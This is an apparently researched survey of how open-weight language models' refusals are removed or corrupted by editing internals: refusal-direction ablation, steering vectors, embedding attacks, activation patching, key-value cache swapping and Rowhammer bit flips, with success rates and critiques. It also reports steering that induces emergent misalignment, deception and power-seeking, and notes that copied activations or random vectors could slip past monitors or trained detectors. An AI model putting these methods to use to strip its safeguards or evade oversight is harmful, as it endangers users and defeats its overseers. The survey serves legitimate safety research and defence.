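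Several refinements try to limit this kind of collateral change. Plain deletion sets the component to zero for every prompt, although the average harmless prompt may have a component somewhat above or below zero. An affine version moves it to the harmless average instead:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top x) + \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Another refinement first removes from $\hat{r}$ its component along the average harmless activation, then restores the rows of the edited matrices to their original lengths to keep the overall scale of the activations the same. Young notes that the evidence for this refinement comes mainly from blog posts.

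Across the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison, the average score over five benchmarks changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Attackers who tune their edits usually watch how far the model's first-word probabilities move on harmless prompts, but this measure was useless for predicting lost ability, with a correlation of −0.03. Divergence measured over whole answers was a somewhat better predictor, at −0.48. Trying to remove refusal completely could reduce ability much more. The correction for rescaled outputs that lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusals by 19.9 points also lowered its average ability by 21.4 points, with most of the loss in programming.

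In 41 of the 42 models, the edit reduced refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, a change that legitimate users might welcome. A model that has stopped refusing is also not necessarily useful to a criminal. The HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% of the non-refusals in the four larger pairs harmful, and the rest were evasive, wrong or innocuous. In a study of edited programming models that Young cites, the models complied with requests to insert security flaws into code, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

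Effects on judgement are harder to detect because they can appear in tasks where no one would expect refusals. Young cites one experiment in which models with refusal removed made more optimistic decisions than the originals on a task that neither version refused.

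## Adding vectors to change behaviour

Directional ablation can only remove something a model already represents, whereas adding a vector, known as activation steering, can push the model towards any behaviour for which someone has found a suitable vector. Developers use activation steering to adjust a model's tone, reduce flattery or enforce an output format without retraining. It can also stop a model from refusing, and several research groups have found that this can happen even when the vector is unrelated to safety.

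### How steering works

Steering replaces an activation $x$ at a chosen layer with

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector $r$ to make Gemma refuse a harmless request, they used $v = r$ and $\alpha = 1$. Subtracting the vector corresponds to $\alpha = -1$.

Most steering vectors come from contrasting prompts. A widely used method is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) examine in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. CAA uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which shows the trait being studied. The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, subtracts one letter's activation from the other's, and averages the differences over many questions. The two prompts are identical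 up to the letter, so the subtraction cancels out the rest of the question.

Sparse autoencoders supply ready-made vectors. An autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each direction gets a label based on the text that activates it. Someone who wants the model to write more about Python can add the direction labelled "Python". One can also search for $v$ by gradient descent, a method that *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) credits to Nishant Subramani and colleagues. This search requires the weights because it computes gradients through the model. Contrasting prompts requires only read access to activations, and applying a finished vector requires only write access to them.

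The value of $\alpha$ means little by itself because activations differ in length across models and layers. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets $\alpha = c\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average length of an activation at the layer where $v$ is added and $c$ ranges from 0.25 to 2. Since $v$ has length 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation when $c = 1$.

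Adding too large a vector makes the model incoherent, partly for geometric reasons. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so adding one of length $c\mu$ to an activation of length $\mu$ gives a vector of length about $\mu\sqrt{1 + c^2}$. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, which shrinks the activation's original content to $1/\sqrt{1 + c^2}$ of its size, or 80% at $c = 0.75$ and 45% at $c = 2$. Later layers then receive a weaker signal from the prompt, mixed with a large signal unlike anything in their training.

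The effect of steering tends to rise with strength and then fall sharply. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful behaviour and measured the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent. It was 0.3% at strength 1, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At strength 5, only 4 of the model's 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

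The effect also depends on the layer. Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors weakened refusal in Llama-3.1 8B most when added at layer 16 of 32, and much less in the last layers. This is plausibly because few layers remain to act on a late addition and the next token is already largely determined.

### Deliberate attacks

Haoran Wang and Kai Shu published an early steering attack, the Trojan Activation Attack, in 2023. According to Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, attacks of that kind depend heavily on contrasting datasets that someone has to write by hand. Their own method, the Activation Steering Attack, can start from random noise. They draw a random vector $\delta$ and rescale it to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across its coordinates as the activation $h$:

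$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h)$$

The result has the same length as the activation, so the attack corresponds to $c = 1$. Without this rescaling, the model's output could degenerate. Gu and colleagues tried the attack on 100 harmful requests at every intermediate layer of 12 open-weight models, one layer at a time. The table gives the success rates for four of the chat models.

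| Model | No attack | Best single layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The last column allows one attempt per layer, so the result for the best single layer is a better guide to what one fixed intervention does. Even that result depends on the random vector chosen. Three different vectors gave 42%, 56% and 65% on Llama-3.1 8B.

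An attacker who has the weights can do better than chance. Gu and colleagues also computed the gradient of the model's loss on a harmful opening, such as "Here are steps to make a bomb", with respect to the activation, and built a vector from the gradient's signs. At the best layer, this raised the success rate from 45% to 74% on the Qwen chat model and from 41% to 82% on Llama-3.1 8B. With a refusal as the target text instead, the rates were only 28% and 49%.

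They also combined random steering with the text-based attack GCG. On Llama-3.1 8B, GCG alone succeeded on 14% of requests and the combination on 93%. But steering alone had already reached 92% on the same at-least-one-layer measure, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the two attacks reinforce each other.

Gu and colleagues found that the most vulnerable layer varied, which makes models harder to defend. It was the 24th of 28 layers in the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and the 19th in the chat version, and it changed again after training against such perturbations. Many models also had several peaks in vulnerability. Some of this variation may be noise, since results differed considerably between random vectors. A more consistent finding was that the same requests tended to succeed at many layers, so vulnerability depended more on the request than on the layer.

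*Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight open-weight models, compared two more systematic ways of finding a vector. Universal Steering trains a predictor on labelled prompts, derives a vector at each layer from the predictor's gradients, and steers all layers. Representation Engineering takes the main axis of variation among differences between paired prompts and steers only the most influential layers. For each method, the researchers looked for the highest steering strength at which a model still mostly refused and the lowest at which it mostly produced gibberish. They then searched between the two for the strength that gave the most compliance on 10 validation requests, and used it on 100 others.

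| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3 70B (4-bit) | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

The larger GPT-OSS model mostly refused at strengths up to 75 and mostly produced gibberish from 100, and the search found no usable strength between them. The model may still be vulnerable to another method, since each method also failed, or nearly failed, on a Phi-4 model that the other could break. Agarwal and colleagues infer from the low strengths that worked on Llama, all below 1, that it needed less steering than the others, but that comparison requires knowing the magnitude of each model's activations. They also used one model, Grok-4, both to write the test requests and to judge the answers.

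Attackers can also refine a vector after computing it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) splits CAA vectors into a part along "sharp" directions, where the curvature is high, and a remainder. Subtracting a complete safety vector from Qwen2.5 7B made it comply fully or partly with 68% of harmful requests, and subtracting only the remainder raised this to 80%. On Llama-3.1 8B, the figures were 33% and 40%. The sharp part alone was useless to an attacker, because it left Llama refusing every request and made many of Qwen's answers incoherent. The improvements are modest and the tests were small, with 50 requests for Qwen and 100 for Llama, but the results suggest that part of a typical steering vector damages the output without helping to change the behaviour.

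### Accidental loss of refusal

A developer who steers a model for an ordinary purpose can weaken its refusals without meaning to. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by adding 1,000 random vectors, one at a time, to each of three models and trying each vector on 100 harmful requests. Without steering, the models refused every request. At strengths that barely changed general ability, a random vector made Llama-3.1 8B comply with 4.6% of requests on average and Qwen2.5 7B with 3.8%. Their judge counted incoherent answers as safe, and a person who checked 100 of the answers it marked harmful confirmed that 94 were harmful.

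They then tried 1,000 sparse autoencoder features on Llama. The average rate of compliance with harmful requests was again 4.6%, though the features were added at a later layer than the random vectors. In a test on a single request under identical conditions, the rate was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with features than with random vectors. Of the features, 817 made the model comply with at least one harmful request and 353 with at least five, compared with 387 random vectors that reached five. Some of the worst features had innocuous labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", so the labels are a poor guide to the danger. A feature for modal verbs may weaken refusal just because it's a large addition to the residual stream.

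The effect of any one vector is also hard to predict. The most harmful feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked on one category of harm was often little better than average on another, so a developer can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a few requests. Korznikov and colleagues confirmed the problem outside the laboratory using Goodfire's public steering interface. With the interface's default settings, the "brand identity" feature led Llama-3.1 8B to write a scam email and other harmful texts, often after a disclaimer or under the pretext of fiction.

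An average compliance rate of a few percent can understate the risk, because an attacker who can choose the vectors can raise it. Korznikov and colleagues collected 20 random vectors that each made a model answer the same harmful request, averaged them, and tested the average on the 99 other requests. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3 7B and roughly doubled, to 50.4%, on Llama-3.1 70B. It fell on Qwen2.5 32B, so the method isn't reliable. The attacker has to be able to add vectors and see the answers, but doesn't need the weights or read access to activations.

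*Steering Externalities* considers a case in which the developer adds a fixed vector to make the model more useful, and attackers can only send text. It tests a compliance vector, which reduces refusals of harmless requests, and a vector that makes the model answer in JSON, a structured data format. On Gemma 7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

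Both vectors also made the models less safe. With plain harmful requests, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it on Llama-2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. CoP, an automated attack that rewrites requests using persuasive strategies, succeeded against Llama-2 on 77% of requests without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. The compliance result is not very surprising, because the researchers computed that vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers to harmless instructions and pointing it away from refusal, which is close to how an attacker would build one. The JSON result is more worrying because that vector's training data had nothing to do with refusal.

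Their explanation centres on the first few words of the answer. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first $k$ tokens times the probability of the rest given those tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; P(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

Safety training works mainly by making openings such as "Sorry, I can't" very likely. Once an answer has begun with "Sure, here is" or the opening bracket of a JSON object, the most likely continuation is the rest of a helpful answer. A vector therefore only needs to change the opening to bypass the model's safety training.

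To test this, the researchers took harmful answers that another model had written and measured how much steering changed the probability of each token. The first few tokens changed most, although the vector was applied throughout. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because several sentences into a harmful answer the next word is fairly predictable with or without steering. Cao and colleagues provide better support. They steered only while the model read the prompt and wrote its first three tokens, and still obtained complete harmful answers.

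### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the effect?

Li and colleagues propose that a steering vector weakens refusal to the extent that it points away from the refusal direction. They computed CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six chat models, applied each at several strengths, and tested the models on 100 harmful requests. On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The effect was much larger when the requests included a simple jailbreak, such as an instruction to begin the answer with a given sentence. Depending on the trait, steering then raised the success rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

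A vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect on attacks much better than the meaning of the trait did. Steering towards sycophancy made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful. Cosine similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how strongly vectors changed the success rate in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise the success rate by about 18 points for each unit of strength. A vector that pointed towards refusal also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while one that pointed away reduced them.

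A correlation across a small set of vectors could reflect something else the vectors share, so Li and colleagues used directional ablation to remove the refusal direction from the steering vectors before adding them. The cleaned vectors' effect on safety was typically only 15% to 25% smaller, whereas it should have almost disappeared if overlap were the full explanation. In Qwen2.5 14B, the average change in success rate under the opening-sentence attack fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may turn the cleaned vector back towards refusal.

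Korznikov and colleagues reject the overlap explanation for their own results. They compared the 30 most harmful autoencoder features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. Among the seven that broke the most requests, it ranged from −0.022 to 0.024. Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector's similarity to a fixed one would typically differ from zero by about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. The harmful features are therefore about as close to the refusal direction as random vectors would be, and some point towards refusal. At the strength used, adding such a feature moves the activation along the refusal direction by less than 2% of the activation's length. Suppressing one shared direction also wouldn't easily explain why most vectors worked on some requests and not others.

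The two sets of results are compatible if a vector can weaken refusal in more than one way. Trait vectors overlap with the refusal direction far more than random vectors do, and this overlap is a good predictor of which trait vectors are dangerous, but removing it leaves most of the danger. Random vectors and features have almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that these vectors and features disrupt the nonlinear computation that produces refusal in the early and middle layers.

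The averaging experiment is some evidence that the 20 successful vectors share a direction. If they had nothing relevant in common, their average would be just another random vector. Averaging shrinks their unrelated parts by a factor of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ but preserves any shared part, so rescaling the average to the original length makes a weak shared component up to 4.5 times as large. The fourfold average increase in compliance suggests that they do share a component. It could be the refusal direction, too weak to detect in any single vector, or something else that affects refusal. Comparing the averaged vector with the refusal direction would help to determine which.

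It is worthwhile for developers to check a steering vector for overlap, but a low score doesn't guarantee safety. *Steering Externalities* recommends repeating safety tests on the steered model whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The vector's source also needs checking, because *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how a third party could tamper with the data used to create it.

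### Behaviour beyond refusal

Steering can also introduce harmful behaviour that the user didn't ask for. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan found that steering vectors they had optimised to make a model write vulnerable code had a similar effect, producing harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended prompts.

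Cao and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of six models on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 programming requests, and averaged the difference between their activations to get a steering vector. They then added this vector to the original model at strength 3 and tested the original, fine-tuned and steered versions on two collections of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both harmful and coherent, which was never above 4.3% for the original models.

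| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.5 | 18.2 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.4 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.8 | 23.3 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7 | 57.5 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.6 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering did more harm than fine-tuning in every model. The steered models' answers also usually contained less stray programming material, which often revealed that a model had been fine-tuned. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the insecure examples mattered. Vectors based on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also worked.

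Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is a more severe risk than fine-tuning, but they didn't compare the two at equal strength. In Qwen3.5 27B, they added three times the average difference at each of four consecutive layers. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so steering moved the model several times as far along that vector as fine-tuning had. At strength 1, the same model gave almost no harmful answers. The experiment does show that an attacker can extract a weak change from one model and amplify it. The Llama result is the clearest example, because fine-tuning alone had hardly affected that model on StrongREJECT.

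The tests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, are also narrower than the name "emergent misalignment" implies. They consist of requests that a safe model should refuse, so a high score mainly indicates that the model refuses less often. Betley and colleagues stressed that their models could become misaligned on open-ended questions while still refusing direct requests for harm. Dunefsky and Cohan's result is closer to that finding.

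Some behaviours respond to steering much better than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1 8B and had a judge model score from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each one. They compared steering with asking the model to adopt the behaviour.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
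| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think steering can amplify a general tendency but can't supply the facts needed to imitate Marie Curie. Power-seeking, sycophancy and making things up were among the behaviours that steering increased most compared with prompting. This suggests an attacker would find it easier to make a model less honest than to give it a detailed false identity. The exact ranking of behaviour types is uncertain because, in their separate test of different steering strengths, personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower than persona types, though public figures came last in both tests.

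Steered answers were much less coherent than prompted ones, with an average score of 49.3 across all trials compared with about 88, and many drifted away from the question. Bas and Novak also could not predict which vectors would work from the distance between the contrasting activations (the correlation was −0.045). Anyone trying to find harmful vectors or rule them out therefore has to test candidates on the model.

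### Can a model detect steering?

A model that could detect someone altering its activations might report the tampering. In 2025 Jack Lindsey reported that some Claude models could occasionally detect such changes without being trained to. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies the same ability in open-weight models. The researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations, tell the model that someone may have injected a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.

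At a moderate injection strength, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections, with no false positives. The base version answered yes about 40% of the time with or without an injection, so its answers did not indicate whether one had occurred. Tests of successive training checkpoints of an OLMo model showed that the ability to detect injections appeared with preference optimisation, not with the earlier instruction tuning.

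They also traced part of the mechanism. Features soon after the injection layer respond to unusual changes in many directions. When active, they suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Refusal training seems to strengthen this default "no", perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. Deleting the refusal direction raised detection in Gemma from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A trained bias vector improved detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms.

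These rates come from prompts that describe the experiment and ask the question. When the researchers asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, detection fell and false alarms increased. An attacker is unlikely to ask, so a working alarm would need a separate process to ask the question and act on the answer.

Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to report whether a vector was present and name its concept. The training set contained 500 concepts, along with clean runs and random vectors that the models had to ignore. On 121 new concepts, Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% correctly. The weakest model, Llama-3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven raised a false alarm on clean runs.

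Fonseca Rivera and Africa had expected such training to work because a simple statistical test can, in principle, find an added vector. If activations vary around their mean with covariance $\Sigma$, the strength of the signal is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

It grows with steering strength and is largest for directions in which activations normally vary little. The experiments showed the expected threshold. Gemma 2 9B detected no injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

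The trained models recognise a particular family of vectors, which leaves an attacker many other vectors to try. All the training vectors came from CAA. Gemma detected vectors from other methods well when they pointed in a similar direction, but it detected only 1% of those from principal component analysis, which finds the main axis of variation. It had also been trained to disregard random vectors, and it disregarded 94% of those of the same length. This is a serious gap because Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can also break refusal. Detection training also reduced general ability, severely in the case of Gemma, whose GSM8K score fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the fine-tuning at 90% strength kept detection intact but raised the score to only 33.2%.

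Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained version of each model gave the intended wrong answer more often than the original. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% in Gemma and from 24.2% to 28.6% in Qwen2.5 7B. Part of the difference arises because strong steering made the original models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent.

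That can't explain the results on harmful requests. Without any steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 1% of them before detection training and 23% after it. With a compliance vector added, the trained version's compliance rate was 32 to 36 percentage points higher than the original's at every strength tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute this partly to fine-tuning, which can erode refusal even when the training data are harmless. They also point out that the training rewarded the model only for reporting the vector, so it did not train the later layers to cancel the vector's effect on the answer.

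## Injecting, copying and corrupting internal state

Steering adds a prepared vector to the model's activations. An attacker can also optimise the vectors that enter the first layer, overwrite activations with ones recorded from another run, or tamper with the key-value cache. Most of these attacks require access to the weights or control of the running model, but for a few attacks on the cache, the attacker only has to send text.

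### Optimising the input vectors

Searching for a string of words that jailbreaks a model is slow. The gradient of the model's loss shows how to change each input vector to make a harmful answer more likely, but the changed vector almost never matches the embedding of a real token. The text-based attack GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on many candidates to find one that helps. An embedding attack repeatedly moves all the vectors a small step in the direction the gradient indicates, without ever converting them back into words.

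Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append a few free vectors $e$ to the embedded request $x$ and update them as follows:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_e\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x \,\|\, e_t),\, y\big)\Big)$$

Here $\|$ joins the two sequences, $F$ gives the model's predictions, and $y$ is an opening such as "Sure, here is a guide". The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model assigns that opening a low probability. The sign function keeps only the direction of each coordinate's gradient, so every coordinate moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The researchers set no limit on how far the vectors can move. The attacker needs no example of a harmful answer, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue, as it does when steering changes only the first few tokens.

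*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the attack, which needed an average of only 8.8 steps to make Llama-2 7B begin an affirmative answer to every request in a standard harmful set. The model sometimes then repeated one phrase over and over. The 2024 version does not change the request's own vectors, because changing them risked producing poorer text.

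The later experiments covered four open-weight models. With vectors optimised separately for each request, nearly every attack succeeded at some point during the optimisation. Counting a success at any point is generous. In one Llama-2 setting, it gave a success rate of 100%, compared with 68.5% when only the first response that began as intended was counted.

One set of vectors can also work on many requests. Schwinn and colleagues optimised a universal attack on 130 requests, a quarter of the collection, and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 88.8% of them after 30 iterations and 93.6% after 90. Fine-tuning Llama-2 to remove its refusals needed 50 iterations to reach 88.8% and used about four times as much memory. These success rates come from keyword matching, so they measure how often the model avoided stock refusals. A separate toxicity classifier detected significantly more toxic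 answers under attack in three of the four models, but nobody checked whether the instructions in those answers were correct.

The same method can test whether unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, has worked. One public Llama-2 model had been trained this way to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books, and the unlearned model answered 3.6%. Under the best embedding attack, the unlearned model answered 30.9%, even though the attack's target openings did not contain the answers. Vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions did almost as well on the rest, with 28.6%.

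These figures make the attack look stronger than it is. The attack succeeded on a question if any of its many responses contained the answer, while the original model had one try. Sampling 100 answers per question from the unlearned model, without any attack, recovered 27.8% of the answers. The experiment is good evidence that unlearning had left knowledge in the model, but weaker evidence that extracting it requires an embedding attack. A second test used facts about fictitious people that the model could have learned only from the researchers' fine-tuning. After unlearning, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacks raised it to 0.49 to 0.54.

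Researchers have since used embedding attacks to test defences such as circuit breakers. All the experiments above used models that the researchers ran themselves. The attacker needs access to the weights in order to compute gradients, and also needs a way to enter vectors in place of text. If a hosted service accepts embeddings and runs an open-weight model, a customer could in principle optimise the vectors on a private copy and submit them. Vectors made for one model cannot be used directly on another, because each model has its own embedding space.

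### Copying state from another run

Interpretability researchers developed activation patching to find out which part of a model causes a behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researcher records the activations from the Paris run, $A$, and then repeats the Rome run, $B$, with one activation replaced:

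$$x_i^{(l)}(B) \;\leftarrow\; x_i^{(l)}(A)$$

Every later layer computes from the copied vector. If the model now answers "Paris", the activation at layer $l$ and position $i$ carried information that decides the city. Repeating the test at every layer and position shows where that information sits. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to gender bias in 2020, and Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version of it in 2022 to find where a GPT model recalls facts.

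A researcher wants to patch as little as possible so that the result identifies a cause, while an attacker can copy as much state as it takes to get a particular output. To defeat a refusal, the attacker could record a run in which the model answers a harmless request and copy some of the activations into a run on a harmful one. But patching is less selective than directional ablation because it replaces everything at the chosen location, including whatever the model had worked out there about the request. The attacker must therefore overwrite the signal to refuse without erasing the question. One possible advantage is that a monitor looking for unusually large vectors would miss the copied ones, since each is an ordinary activation of normal length.

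There is far less evidence for patching as an attack than for ablation or steering. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* and *Activation Surgery* are close to patching, since both overwrite hidden states during a run, and both assume the attacker controls the computation. The closest to a systematic test of wholesale copying is an experiment on the key-value cache, which changes the topic of an answer but doesn't try to defeat a refusal.

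### Tampering with the model's memory

A model that uses a cache does not reread the earlier text when it writes its next token. It relies on the stored keys $K$ and values $v_j$, which attention combines using a query $q$ computed from the current token:

$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. If someone changes the stored entries, the model continues from the changed entries even though the conversation on the screen is the same as before.

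Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, exploit this with an attack called history swapping. They asked Qwen 3 models to explain how to extract espresso. They separately ran each model on a prompt about the life cycle of a star and saved the cache. Partway through the espresso answer, they overwrote the most recent 25%, 50% or 75% of its cache with entries from the star run. They varied the model size (4 billion to 32 billion parameters), the answer length, the timing of the swap, and whether it covered all layers or only the first or last quarter.

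The topic changed in 64 of the 324 configurations, or about 20%, and all 64 were full swaps, covering every layer. The design implies that only a third of the configurations were full swaps, which would put the success rate of a full swap at about 59%. Some answers switched to stars immediately and stayed there, some alternated between stars and coffee, and some continued with coffee for a long time before switching.

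Larger swaps did not always have larger effects. In one series with Qwen 3 8B, replacing 25% of the cache changed the topic after a delay, replacing 50% made the model repeat itself until it ran out of space, and replacing 75% changed the topic immediately, though the answer still ended with a table of espresso variables. The untouched quarter of the cache still held the original prompt, and apparently also the plan for a table. Swapping only the last quarter of the layers never changed the topic, but in one case it made a numbered list go back from 8 to 6.

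History swapping requires both read and write access to the cache, either in storage or as it moves between pieces of hardware. The experiments used one pair of harmless topics on models run in the laboratory. They show that copied cache data can redirect an answer, but the attacker had poor control over whether and when it did.

It takes less skill to damage the cache than to redirect the model with it. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, added noise to stored keys, set keys to zero, or rotated them. If $\delta$ is the change to a key, the raw attention score for that token changes by at most

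$$\left|\frac{q^\top \delta}{\sqrt{d}}\right| \le \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

so a larger change or a longer query allows a larger error. On SQuAD, where a model must find the exact words in a passage that answer a question, tampering cut the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 77.4 to 7.2. Accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell by just over 23%. When the model answered from retrieved documents, tampering after retrieval did more harm than tampering before it. Agents carrying out tasks in several steps were unaffected, but the researchers had tested them only with mild changes.

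This attack also requires write access during a run, and the researchers demonstrated it only in the laboratory. It makes answers worse without steering them towards anything the attacker chose. The paper also tests three simple defences, including periodically clearing part of the cache. Accuracy was 60% with each defence, but it was also 60% for the undefended models under attack, so the test provides little evidence about whether the defences work.

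### Flipping single bits

An attacker without authorised access to the cache might still corrupt it through the hardware. A program that rapidly and repeatedly accesses certain rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, even if those rows belong to another program. This technique, called Rowhammer, works on some graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models. The attacker would typically be another customer renting time on the same GPU.

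Models often store each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, several for the scale and the rest for the detail. In one common format, flipping the top scale bit can multiply a small number by 65,536. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025), in *CacheTrap*, looked for places in the cache where one flip would force a model to give a chosen answer, whatever the question. They took a public model and found the layers that most change the spread of its activations. Within those layers, they looked for the largest stored values at the last token of the prompt, where the model has already combined nearly all of the context, and tested flips on 100 sample questions.

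They then attacked five models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on multiple-choice or classification tasks. For every model, task and target answer, the best flip forced that answer at least 97% of the time. The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact weights, because the vulnerable places were the same before and after fine-tuning. The researchers say the attack should work on any model with the same architecture, but all their victims were fine-tuned from the public models they had searched, so this may well not hold for an independently trained model.

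Al Nahian and colleagues also carried out the attack on a physical NVIDIA A6000 GPU in the laboratory. A flip took 23 to 32 milliseconds, while Llama-3.1 8B took about 226 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt, so there was time to corrupt the cache before the answer began. The flip forced each of the four possible answers on a set of science questions. These tasks allow only a few outputs, and the researchers did not test whether a flip could produce a chosen sentence or stop a refusal.

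A flip of this kind lasts for one request, but a flip in a shared part of the cache would affect many. Servers such as vLLM store the keys and values of a common system prompt once, and every request that begins with that prompt reads the same copy. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, simulated flips in such a shared copy by changing bits in software while vLLM served Qwen3-8B. They avoided the top scale bit because flipping it made the answers incoherent in two of three trials, which would reveal the attack. Flipping the largest detail bit changes a number by only about a quarter to a half of its value. The table gives the average effect of this flip across 30 randomly chosen places, on questions the model had answered correctly before the flip.

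| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Short factual questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Changed programs usually still work, but a one-word answer is often wrong once it changes. The 59% figure is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected answers such as "Tamar River" for "Tamar". When the researchers read the answers themselves, they got 47%. Some of the changes are ordinary numerical noise. Changing only which requests the server processed together altered 11% of the programs without breaking any, and made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong.

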